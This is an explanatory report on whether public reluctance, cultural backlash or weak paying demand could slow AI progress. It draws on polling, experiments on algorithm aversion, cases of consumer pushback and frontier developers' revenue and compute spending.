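# Could public reluctance, cultural backlash or weak demand slow AI progress?

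## What would it mean for resistance or weak demand to slow AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly over the past decade, and the best now write large pieces of software and produce new mathematics. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most forecasts of AI progress extrapolate growth in its inputs, chiefly computing power, better methods and money. People supply these inputs and can withhold them. Customers can decline to pay, workers can strike, towns can refuse a data centre, voters can back politicians who promise restrictions, and shareholders can sell. Some of these acts would slow the development of AI, some would slow only its use, and some would do neither.

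### Progress and diffusion

AI progress means growth in what the most capable systems can do, while diffusion means the spread of existing systems through homes, firms and governments. The two often rise together because better systems tend to attract more users, but either can increase without the other.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give an example of AI progress running ahead of diffusion. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and so do better on hard problems, hardly anyone was using them. Their use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which decides automatically when a question needs the slower kind of model. This change in product design closed much of the gap between progress and diffusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,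 had at times described GPT-5 as a step in usability more than a leap in capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path into society into four stages: models gain capabilities, companies build products on them, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the early stages with a language model, a code editor built on it, and people who make simple apps with AI. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last can be very slow. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society gradually even if capabilities keep advancing fast. Evidence that offices are slow to adopt AI therefore fits their view well, but it is not by itself a reason to expect weaker models next year.

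Diffusion affects progress through money and chips. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, the policy writer Leicht argues that investors will keep funding larger systems only if they see existing ones at work in the economy. On that argument, slow diffusion eventually deprives AI progress of funding. But Leicht also points out that serving customers and doing research compete for the same limited supply of chips, so in the short run a developer with fewer customers may have more computing power left for research.

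### The inputs and who pays for them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run models. It has grown because chips improved and companies bought many more of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop, estimates that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by a factor of about 2.5. The largest cloud companies pay for much of this. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that their capital expenditure on AI, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, would reach nearly $700 billion that year. *The finances of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists a June projection that capital expenditure at five big technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they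 would have to draw on savings or outside money.

Frontier developers rent much of their compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. Banks, insurers and investment funds lent nearly $50 billion against future lease payments, and two suppliers, Broadcom and Google, promised to absorb part of the losses if the payments stopped. The loans pay for chips and buildings, but a data centre also needs a site, a large power connection and permits, which a local authority can refuse even when the financing is in place.

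Algorithms are the methods by which developers turn compute into capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, and they cite one estimate of sixfold. This progress takes compute as well as time, because researchers have to test their ideas, so a shortage of compute would slow it too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Around a tenth went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The share for final runs was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers.

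AI developers pay researchers in salaries and, often, shares, whose value depends on what investors think the company is worth. Training data used to be mostly text written by people, but models now need more new text than is available, according to Genewein and colleagues. Developers increasingly fill the gap with AI-generated material and simulated practice, both of which require compute. Conversations with millions of users may also help, in which case losing a customer means losing a little data as well as the subscription.

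The last input is capital, which developers use to buy the others. It matters most when a developer spends more than it earns. Using press reports of Anthropic's projections, Epoch AI estimated that the company took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $9.7 billion, so investors had to supply the difference. Of that spending, $4.1 billion went to research compute and $2.7 billion to serving customers.

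### From attitude to capability

Reluctance, backlash and weak demand can each start a slowdown, and they need not occur in the same people. Reluctance means that people do not want the product. Backlash means that they want it restricted, for others as well as themselves. A programmer who uses AI all day may still vote for a candidate who wants to rein it in. Weak demand means that people will not pay enough for the product, which requires no hostility. Someone who talks to a free chatbot every evening but would never pay for one adds to weak demand. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) treats distrust as a source of both reluctance and backlash, since it slows adoption and feeds calls for oversight. Reluctance works mainly through revenue, whereas backlash can also work through laws, permits and people's willingness to take jobs in the industry.

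Reluctance, backlash or weak demand can slow AI progress only if three things happen. People must act on their attitudes, for example by cancelling a subscription, striking, voting or selling shares. Those actions must reduce an input to AI development, and that reduction must slow the growth of capability.

Even widespread dislike of AI can have a small direct effect on a developer's finances, as Anthropic's figures for 2025 illustrate. Suppose that 40% of its revenue had come from customers who disliked AI, and that a quarter of them, by revenue, had cancelled. Revenue would have fallen by 10%, or $450 million. The company would also have saved about $270 million on serving those customers, leaving a loss of $180 million, a little over 4% of its budget for research compute. This calculation leaves out the effect on investors, who had funded the company because they expected its revenue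 to multiply. If the cancellations had persuaded them that it would not, the damage could have been many times larger. Anthropic also now relies more on revenue from customers, which had passed an annualised $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Even the $180 million figure is right only if nobody else wanted the capacity. In April 2026 Axios reported that the industry could not buy enough compute to meet demand despite record spending. While such a shortage lasts, a developer can sell the capacity one customer gives up to another customer, so a boycott costs it little or nothing. The boycott would cost it more in a market with idle chips.

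How much a drop in AI compute would slow capability progress depends on who loses it. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to cloud customers, smaller developers and older uses such as social media recommendation systems. If the total shrank, those users might lose compute first, leaving frontier research nearly intact. But frontier research could suffer first if a frontier developer that depends on borrowed money lost its credit while a profitable advertising business kept its chips.

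Genewein and colleagues list societal backlash among the things that might lead governments to slow or cap AI deliberately, but they say economic pressure and rivalry between countries that fear falling behind could override it. Leicht doubts that rivalry would be enough. He argues that sudden job losses and a sense of estrangement give politicians a cause, and that the crackdown that follows reduces deployment and so slows development. He calls progress "homeostatic", after the way a body regulates its own temperature, because faster advances in AI create more friction. Both accounts are arguments about incentives, without estimates of how strong the forces are.

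### Delay, slower growth and halt

"Slowing AI" can mean three things. In a one-off delay, capability stops growing for a while and then resumes at its old rate, so every later milestone arrives late by the same amount. With a lower growth rate, the delay keeps getting longer. In a halt, capability stops growing altogether.

The table uses computing power to illustrate the difference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. The table starts from that rate and applies three hypothetical slowdowns.

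| Case | Quarterly sales after 3 years | After 6 years | Time to reach 16 times today's level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No brake: doubling every 9 months | 16× | 256× | 3 years |
| Delay: no growth for 9 months, then the old rate | 8× | 128× | 3 years 9 months |
| Slower growth: doubling every 18 months | 4× | 16× | 6 years |
| Halt in growth | 1× | 1× | Never |

After three years the delay and the slower growth differ by a factor of two, and an observer could easily mistake one for the other. After six years they differ by a factor of eight. A moratorium (a temporary legal halt, usually on building new data centres) is nominally a delay. Its effect could be milder than that if builders secured equipment during the wait and then caught up, or it could become slower growth if legislators kept renewing it.

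The last row describes only chip sales. Capability would keep improving, because even flat sales add chips to the world's stock every quarter, and methods would keep getting better. Genewein and colleagues multiply their three growth rates (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment, 3 for algorithms) to get about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better methods. If investment stayed flat, the product would still be 4.5, and an advance that used to take twelve months would take about nineteen. The slowdown would probably be larger, because finding better algorithms also takes a lot of compute, but progress would continue. Stopping it would take something that affected every input at once, such as an enforced international ban on research.

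### Why forecasts left resistance out

Forecasters have mostly relied on things they could measure. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes a short history of their methods. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared the growth of computing with estimates of how many operations a human brain performs each second. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, allowing for improvements in algorithms. The 2025 model starts from time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. It then adjusts the trend for changes in compute, labour and data. According to the same work, methods based on compute have a surprisingly good record. Forecasters therefore had little reason to add public hostility, which nobody knew how to measure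 and which has no comparable data going back decades.

Forecasters of this school do not assume that inputs will grow at the same rate forever. The 2025 model allows for limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international panel of experts, describes it as plausible that progress will slow or level off before 2030, and the passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin gives shortages of data or energy as examples of causes. Resistance could contribute to several of these limits without being identified as a cause. For example, the model would show less investment whether investors pulled out because they objected to AI or because interest rates rose.

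Two early essays for forecasting competitions argued that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, left out social factors. In *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril* (2022), Klee complained that forecasters cited only technical considerations. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), Miller complained that they took growing supplies of talent and funding for granted. The fact that forecasters ignored social factors doesn't show that those factors have a large effect. One reader of Miller's essay predicted plenty of outrage but no measures drastic, well-aimed and globally coordinated enough to matter, partly because the outrage would focus on misuse of narrower systems.

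Forecasters also risk counting resistance twice. Some people refused AI products, campaigned against them or declined to invest during the years from which forecasters took their growth rates, so those rates already include whatever effect those people had. To push AI below its trend, resistance has to grow stronger relative to the forces driving AI forward. Leicht's argument that friction rises with the speed of change is a reason to think it might. If he is right, growth rates from years when AI affected fewer jobs reflect less resistance than AI will face later.

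## Do people who distrust AI refuse to use it?

Some do, but many Americans who distrust AI use it anyway. Americans' opinion of AI has been poor since 2023 and has recently worsened among the young, while the number of users has kept growing. Most of the detailed polling is American, and people in China and India seem much less worried.

### What Americans think

In late September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% called it "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Pew Research Center had asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026)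 reports that 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the other three answers, yet the share for "too fast" was almost the same, so that majority probably doesn't consist of undecided people who felt they had to choose.

Pew has the longer record of trends. Since 2021 it has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. The share who were more concerned was 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It rose to 52% by the following summer and has barely changed since.

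Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, and their results show a different trend. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said it does more harm, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Another 52% said it does equal amounts of harm and good. Whether sentiment is falling therefore depends on the starting year. It is clearly worse than in 2025 on Gallup's question, but about the same as in 2023 on both questions.

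The steady average in Pew's series hides large movements by age. The table combines the breakdown of concern by McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, with figures on chatbot use from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2023 | More concerned than excited, 2026 | Ever use chatbots, 2026 |
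| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 42% | 55% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 51% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 47% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 23% |

Adults under 30 went from the least concerned group to the second most concerned, and they are also the most likely to use chatbots. People aged 50 to 64 moved in the opposite direction by almost as much. Gallup also found that the share of under-30s answering "more harm" rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Fear for their jobs is a plausible reason. In Pew's June survey, 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier.

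The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact also rose from 41% to 53% in a year, mostly because more Democrats became concerned (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*).

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. Only 5% of US workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with over half of staff. But people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. If the public comes to share the staff's view of what AI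 can do, it may well become more afraid of losing work. This is a guess based on differences between people at one moment, and the survey measured expectations, not hostility.

### Differences between countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Americans were more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with about a fifth of Indians and 16% of South Koreans. Italians were as worried as Americans.

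Pew's comparison left out China, but the polling company Ipsos included it in 2024. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports that 83% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese figure may overstate enthusiasm nationwide, because Ipsos recruits online and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the country as a whole. In India, only about one person in seven told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, so low concern there may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

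Even after discounting, the gap is large enough to matter for AI progress. American developers sell worldwide, so growing demand abroad can make up for reluctant customers at home. Chinese developers have a home market that seems to welcome AI. American opinion has more influence over things that have to happen in America, such as building data centres there.

### Use keeps rising

More than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, the share of adults who ever use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026 in Pew's surveys, although Pew changed the wording in between. NORC asked the same question three times in 2025, so its trend is easier to trust. In its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI fell from 51% in April to 38% in November for everyday life, and from 58% to 45% for work. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University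 survey, found that 65% of adults had used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

These surveys give different levels of use. Elon's weekly users outnumber Pew's "ever" users, which can't be right if both surveys measure the same thing in the same population a few months apart. Possible reasons are that people may not think of every AI tool as a chatbot and that the two organisations recruit respondents differently. All three surveys show use rising.

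Some people with a poor opinion of AI must also use it, because the percentages are too large for sceptics and users to be separate groups. In the Elon survey, 69% of adults said AI would weaken the bonds between people. If 65% used it weekly, at least 34% of adults must have done both. In Pew's February survey, 63% said "too quickly" and 49% used chatbots, so at least 12% of adults did both. The true overlaps are probably larger, since these minimums assume that every non-user was a sceptic.

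Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, regularly uses AI to create assignments, but she worries about its effect on children and complains that the president won't regulate it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with users of its chatbot Claude in 159 countries, describes hope and alarm more as a tension within each person than as a division into camps. However, the sample would not have included people who had given up on AI.

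Half of American adults told Pew that they never use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues offered these people five possible reasons. Lack of interest came first, with 60% calling it a major reason, followed by worry about personal data (54%) and doubts about accuracy (45%). Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29%. This means that roughly 28% of all adults avoid chatbots largely because of privacy and 23% largely because of accuracy, with much overlap. Distrust therefore keeps a sizeable part of the population away. But Pew's list had no option for people who stay away over concerns about jobs, artists' rights or the climate, so it can't show how many refuse on principle.

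Two thirds of the non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year, while 21% of them, or about 11% of all adults, said they were at least somewhat likely to. If they did, use would keep growing for a while even if no other non-users started.

### Why people use what they distrust

Users get the benefits of AI themselves, while much of the harm they fear would fall on society. In October 2026, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, yet 50% called it good for them personally, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). About 30% of adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said they hurt it. Since only half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users say chatbots help. A person who gives up a useful tool loses its benefits but has no measurable effect on employment or the climate. Voting for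 restrictions requires almost no sacrifice, which is one reason to expect more people to oppose AI by voting than by refusing to use it.

Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, found a similar split in people's views of the economy. In an online poll of more than 7,300 adults, those who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 points. But those who did not expect AI to create more jobs outnumbered those who did by about 30 points.

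Some users have little choice. Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff in April 2025 that using AI well was now a basic expectation of everyone. Competition can also push people to use AI, because an illustrator who refuses it may lose work to one who doesn't. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, report that 86% of creators in a survey by the software company Adobe used generative AI, and that 88% of respondents to a British government consultation wanted AI companies to license the work they train on in every case. Using AI is compatible with wanting its makers to pay for training material. Both percentages are probably higher than they would be across the creative industries, since Adobe sells AI tools and people with grievances are more likely to answer consultations.

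Other people use AI because companies have built it into products they already had. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. That is 11 points more than the share who ever use chatbots, so at least a tenth of adults read AI summaries but don't use chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read such summaries, and it is hard for people to refuse AI they don't notice.

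People also use the word "AI" for many different technologies. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that hostility to "AI" has no single, clear target, and point out that protest posters show everything from killer robots to surveillance cameras and chatbots' water use. Someone who hates face recognition and AI-made pop songs can sincerely say that AI is bad for society and still ask a chatbot to check a contract.

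### Is the hostility that of a vocal minority?

Concern about AI is widespread across parties and age groups. In early summer, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly, as did majorities of every age group. A larger survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state. The parties were further apart in the AP-NORC poll in September, when about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said "too fast". Differences between the pollsters' methods may explain part of that change.

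Strong hostility to AI is less common than unease. In the ABC News poll, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely" bad for society, while 2% called it extremely good. Fewer still are hostile enough to boo AI at graduation ceremonies or to throw acid-filled balloons at a data centre site, as people did in Amsterdam. The vocal-minority claim is therefore right about strong hostility, but it understates how widespread opposition is, because a much larger group is uneasy about AI but keeps using the products.

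Social pressure might turn some of that unease into refusal. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the ethicist Derek Leben, who says people who dislike AI increasingly scrutinise the attitudes of friends, family and coworkers. The effect on use looks small so far, since only 3% of Pew's non-users named fear of being judged as a major reason for not using AI. Wilkins's headline also goes beyond his evidence. He shows that Americans' familiarity with AI and their dislike of it both rose, but not that learning about AI caused the dislike.

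### Experiments on reluctance

Researchers were studying reluctance to use algorithms well before ChatGPT. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast how well business students had done, using data from their applications. Participants could stake a cash bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the first experiment, about two thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with only about a quarter of those who had seen them, including some that were wrong. Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than a person's. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters, so those who had seen its forecasts tended to lose money by betting on the person instead.

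Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received a suggested number and could then revise their guess. Everyone saw the same number, which the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to other people. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The two papers' results may differ because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

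*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and colleagues, combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the task did not need to be tailored to the individual, but the average preference was small, at 0.27 standard deviations. If either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Better models can change whether people think AI is more capable, but they may do less to change people's wish to be treated as individuals.

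*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans) reports 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people in 2023 and 2024. Readers rated the same creative writing about 6% lower on average when they learned that AI had produced it, and the researchers found no reliable way to remove the penalty. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone less when that person admitted to using AI for their work. This gives users a reason to hide their use, so surveys may undercount them.

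AI labels can put off buyers as well as readers. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2025) showed people descriptions of the same products with and without the words "artificial intelligence", and those who saw the words were less willing to buy. The effect was stronger for products that seemed risky. But these were stated intentions, and in one study that involved real money, the AI label did not reduce what people paid. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College gave participants the opening of an AI-written short story and told half of them that a human had written it. Those who knew it was AI-written rated it lower, but both groups gave up the same share of their payment to read the ending and spent as much time reading. Nearly 40% of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story. One experiment with one story isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to distrust surveys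 in which people say they would pay more for human work.

### When customers made companies change course

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that took frequent pictures of the user's screen so that an AI could search them later. Security researchers showed that intruders could read the stored data, and many customers objected to a computer that recorded everything. Within weeks Microsoft switched the feature off by default, promised stronger encryption and required users to confirm their identity before opening it. The protest made Recall safer and delayed it by most of a year, but Microsoft still released it to the public as an option in April 2025.

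Music and image services responded to complaints about "AI slop", the popular name for low-effort, mass-produced AI content. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes how the streaming service Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" tracks amid complaints from artists and users, and Pinterest introduced tools to filter AI images. Spotify still allows music made with AI, but Bandcamp, a smaller shop where fans buy directly from musicians, banned it in January 2026. Bandcamp's customers come largely to support human artists, so the ban put little of its business at risk.

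Li and Banks also studied complaints in 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the term "AI slop". Users objected to distorted bodies, incoherent plots and scenes of cruelty to animals, and to the algorithms that kept showing them such videos. Some distinguished slop from good AI content. Because Li and Banks selected posts that used an insulting term, their sample can't show how common the complaint is. One video they describe, a melodrama about a ginger cat, had 186.5 million views. Platforms that earn money from attention have a reason to keep showing a video like that, even if people call it slop.

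When users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, objected to its AI plans, the company changed its message more than its practices. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced in April 2025 that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Many users threatened to delete the app, and some did. Von Ahn then said he did not see AI replacing employees, but the company kept its AI-made courses. Daily users still grew by 40% over the year to the second quarter. This was at the bottom of Duolingo's forecast range of 40% to 45%, which von Ahn partly blamed on the controversy. Even if the boycott was the only reason growth fell short of 45%, Duolingo lost about 1.7 million daily users to it, out of nearly 50 million.

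### Which uses people come to accept

People seem to get used to AI where they mainly want a correct or useful answer. In Pew's February survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% had asked them for medical advice, and 38% of workers used them for tasks at work. Opinions of AI's competence are improving in some of the same areas. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Americans still rated AI below people on these tasks, so acceptance could grow as the systems improve and more people try them.

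For hiring recommendations, Gallup found essentially no change. That fits the meta-analysis, since job applicants want someone to consider them as individuals. Only 4% of adults told Pew that they used chatbots for companionship, though others may have been too embarrassed to admit it. Writing and music that people value partly because a person made them also look like lasting exceptions, at least where a label reveals the origin. But the evidence for lasting rejection covers only about three years, and the story experiment suggests that people may reject AI less in practice than they do in surveys.

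Resistance to features like Recall is different, because companies can often overcome it by offering a choice and better security. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) suggests that everyday use has spread so easily because most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search. If so, many of them would give it up, or refuse to pay for it, more readily than the user numbers imply. But frontier developers sell general-purpose models, and someone who doesn't want a model to screen job applications may still use it to write their own.

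## Is paying demand strong enough to fund further growth?

In the third quarter of 2026, customers' payments covered about 97% of Anthropic's operating expenses and about 43% of OpenAI's. Outside capital and savings made up the difference. AI users still pay far too little to justify technology companies' planned spending on data centres, but their payments would be enough within about two years if they kept growing as fast as in the past year.

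### From a customer's payment to a better model

A developer's revenue first has to pay for the computing that answers customers' requests. What remains can go to staff, sales and research, and if that isn't enough, the developer needs outside capital or savings:

Research compute = revenue − cost of serving customers − staff and other costs + outside capital and savings

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly revenue can catch up with spending on compute. In 2025, the company's revenue, minus the cost of serving customers, covered less than half of its research compute. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The remaining $13.9 billion was more than its entire compute bill of $8.9 billion, most of which went to research (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s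 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Salaries, sales and other costs exceeded what was left, resulting in an operating loss of $693 million. The 2025 figures come from press reports and the 2026 figures from the company's prospectus, so different accounting may explain a little of the change.

OpenAI depends far more on investors. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, so revenue from customers covered about 43% of roughly $23.5 billion in costs. In 2025 it covered 38%, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion,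 according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Customers are therefore covering a growing share of OpenAI's costs, even though its loss is also growing.

### How much revenue a trillion dollars of data centres needs

The owners of rented data centres have to recover their costs before the chips wear out or become obsolete. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a projection of over $1 trillion of capital expenditure by big technology companies in 2027, compared with $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. To see what users would have to pay to justify one such year of building, suppose that:

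- all of the $1 trillion goes to data centres for AI, with $600 billion for chips and other computing equipment and $400 billion for buildings and power equipment;
- the computing equipment loses its value evenly over five years, and the rest over 20 years;
- investors want a return of 10% a year on the money still tied up;
- electricity, repairs and staff cost $50 billion a year;
- AI companies need $1.72 from users for every dollar they spend on compute, because they have other costs too. This was Anthropic's ratio in the third quarter, when it roughly broke even, according to the research firm Sacra.

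The computing equipment then loses $120 billion of its value each year and the rest loses $20 billion. Over the first five years an average of $650 billion is still tied up, so investors want $65 billion a year. Adding the running costs gives $255 billion a year, which the owners need in rent. To pay that rent and their other costs, AI companies need about $440 billion a year from users. The answer changes a good deal with the life of the chips:

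| Life of computing equipment | Yearly loss of value | Return to investors | Running costs | Rent needed per year | Payments needed from users per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $220bn | $67bn | $50bn | $337bn | $580bn |
| 5 years | $140bn | $65bn | $50bn | $255bn | $440bn |
| 8 years | $95bn | $62bn | $50bn | $207bn | $360bn |

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. Other companies also sell AI, and some of the new capacity will serve search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers, so AI users probably don't have to pay the whole $440 billion. But if companies spent $1 trillion every year, they would have five batches of equipment in service by the fifth year, and users would have to pay about $2.2 trillion a year.

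The two developers' combined revenue grew about fivefold in the year to the third quarter. One more year at that rate would bring it to around $540 billion a year, and two would bring it past $2.2 trillion. That pace would be very hard to sustain, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it expects its own growth rate to decline.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have so far used their revenue and funding to increase their compute faster than the world total, by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the world's compute, their growth will depend on how fast companies build data centres, and so on whether AI users in general pay enough to fund that construction.

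### Signs of weak demand

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) summarises in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by extending the sales of a recent period, such as a month, to a full year. But Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its other products. He also reports that insiders attribute the lack of growth to customers who haven't increased their spending.

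The stall is less severe than it sounds. A steady $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than OpenAI took in during the third quarter, when revenue was still growing. Two months is also a short time, and the immediate cause seems to have been the product. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and some preferred Anthropic's model for coding. Google's newest model was also taking market share, but customers who move from OpenAI to Google are still paying for frontier AI.

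Anthropic's revenue growth had also slowed a few months earlier, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a series of models that people disliked, as well as competition from OpenAI, whose revenue grew by almost 50% in the same quarter. The two companies' combined revenue rose by 48%, from about $18 billion to $27 billion. If demand for AI in general were weakening, both companies should slow down together, but so far they have slowed at different times.

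Anthropic's contracts are a better reason for concern. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn explains that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. If its customers used AI less for even one year, it would still owe much of that money.

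Employers might stop paying for AI if it doesn't make them more money. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. An employer who pays for AI because it produces more code may eventually ask why there are so few new products to sell. However, companies write a lot of software for their own use, which download counts don't include, and a large project can take longer to reach customers than these tools have existed. The study is a good reason not to measure economic value by the amount of code, but it doesn't show that employers have stopped paying.

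### Signs of strong demand

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes these figures from the company's prospectus, along with a "net revenue retention" of approximately 900%. This means that the same group of customers paid about nine times as much as they had the year before, which suggests that they found the product useful.

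Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of these customers. Sacra reports that the 11,900 largest supplied 74% of it over twelve months, averaging about $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%, averaging about $230 each. If a tenth of those smaller customers cancelled in protest, Anthropic would lose under 3% of its revenue. OpenAI is more exposed to public opinion because it has over 100 million paying users and gets about half its revenue from consumers, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

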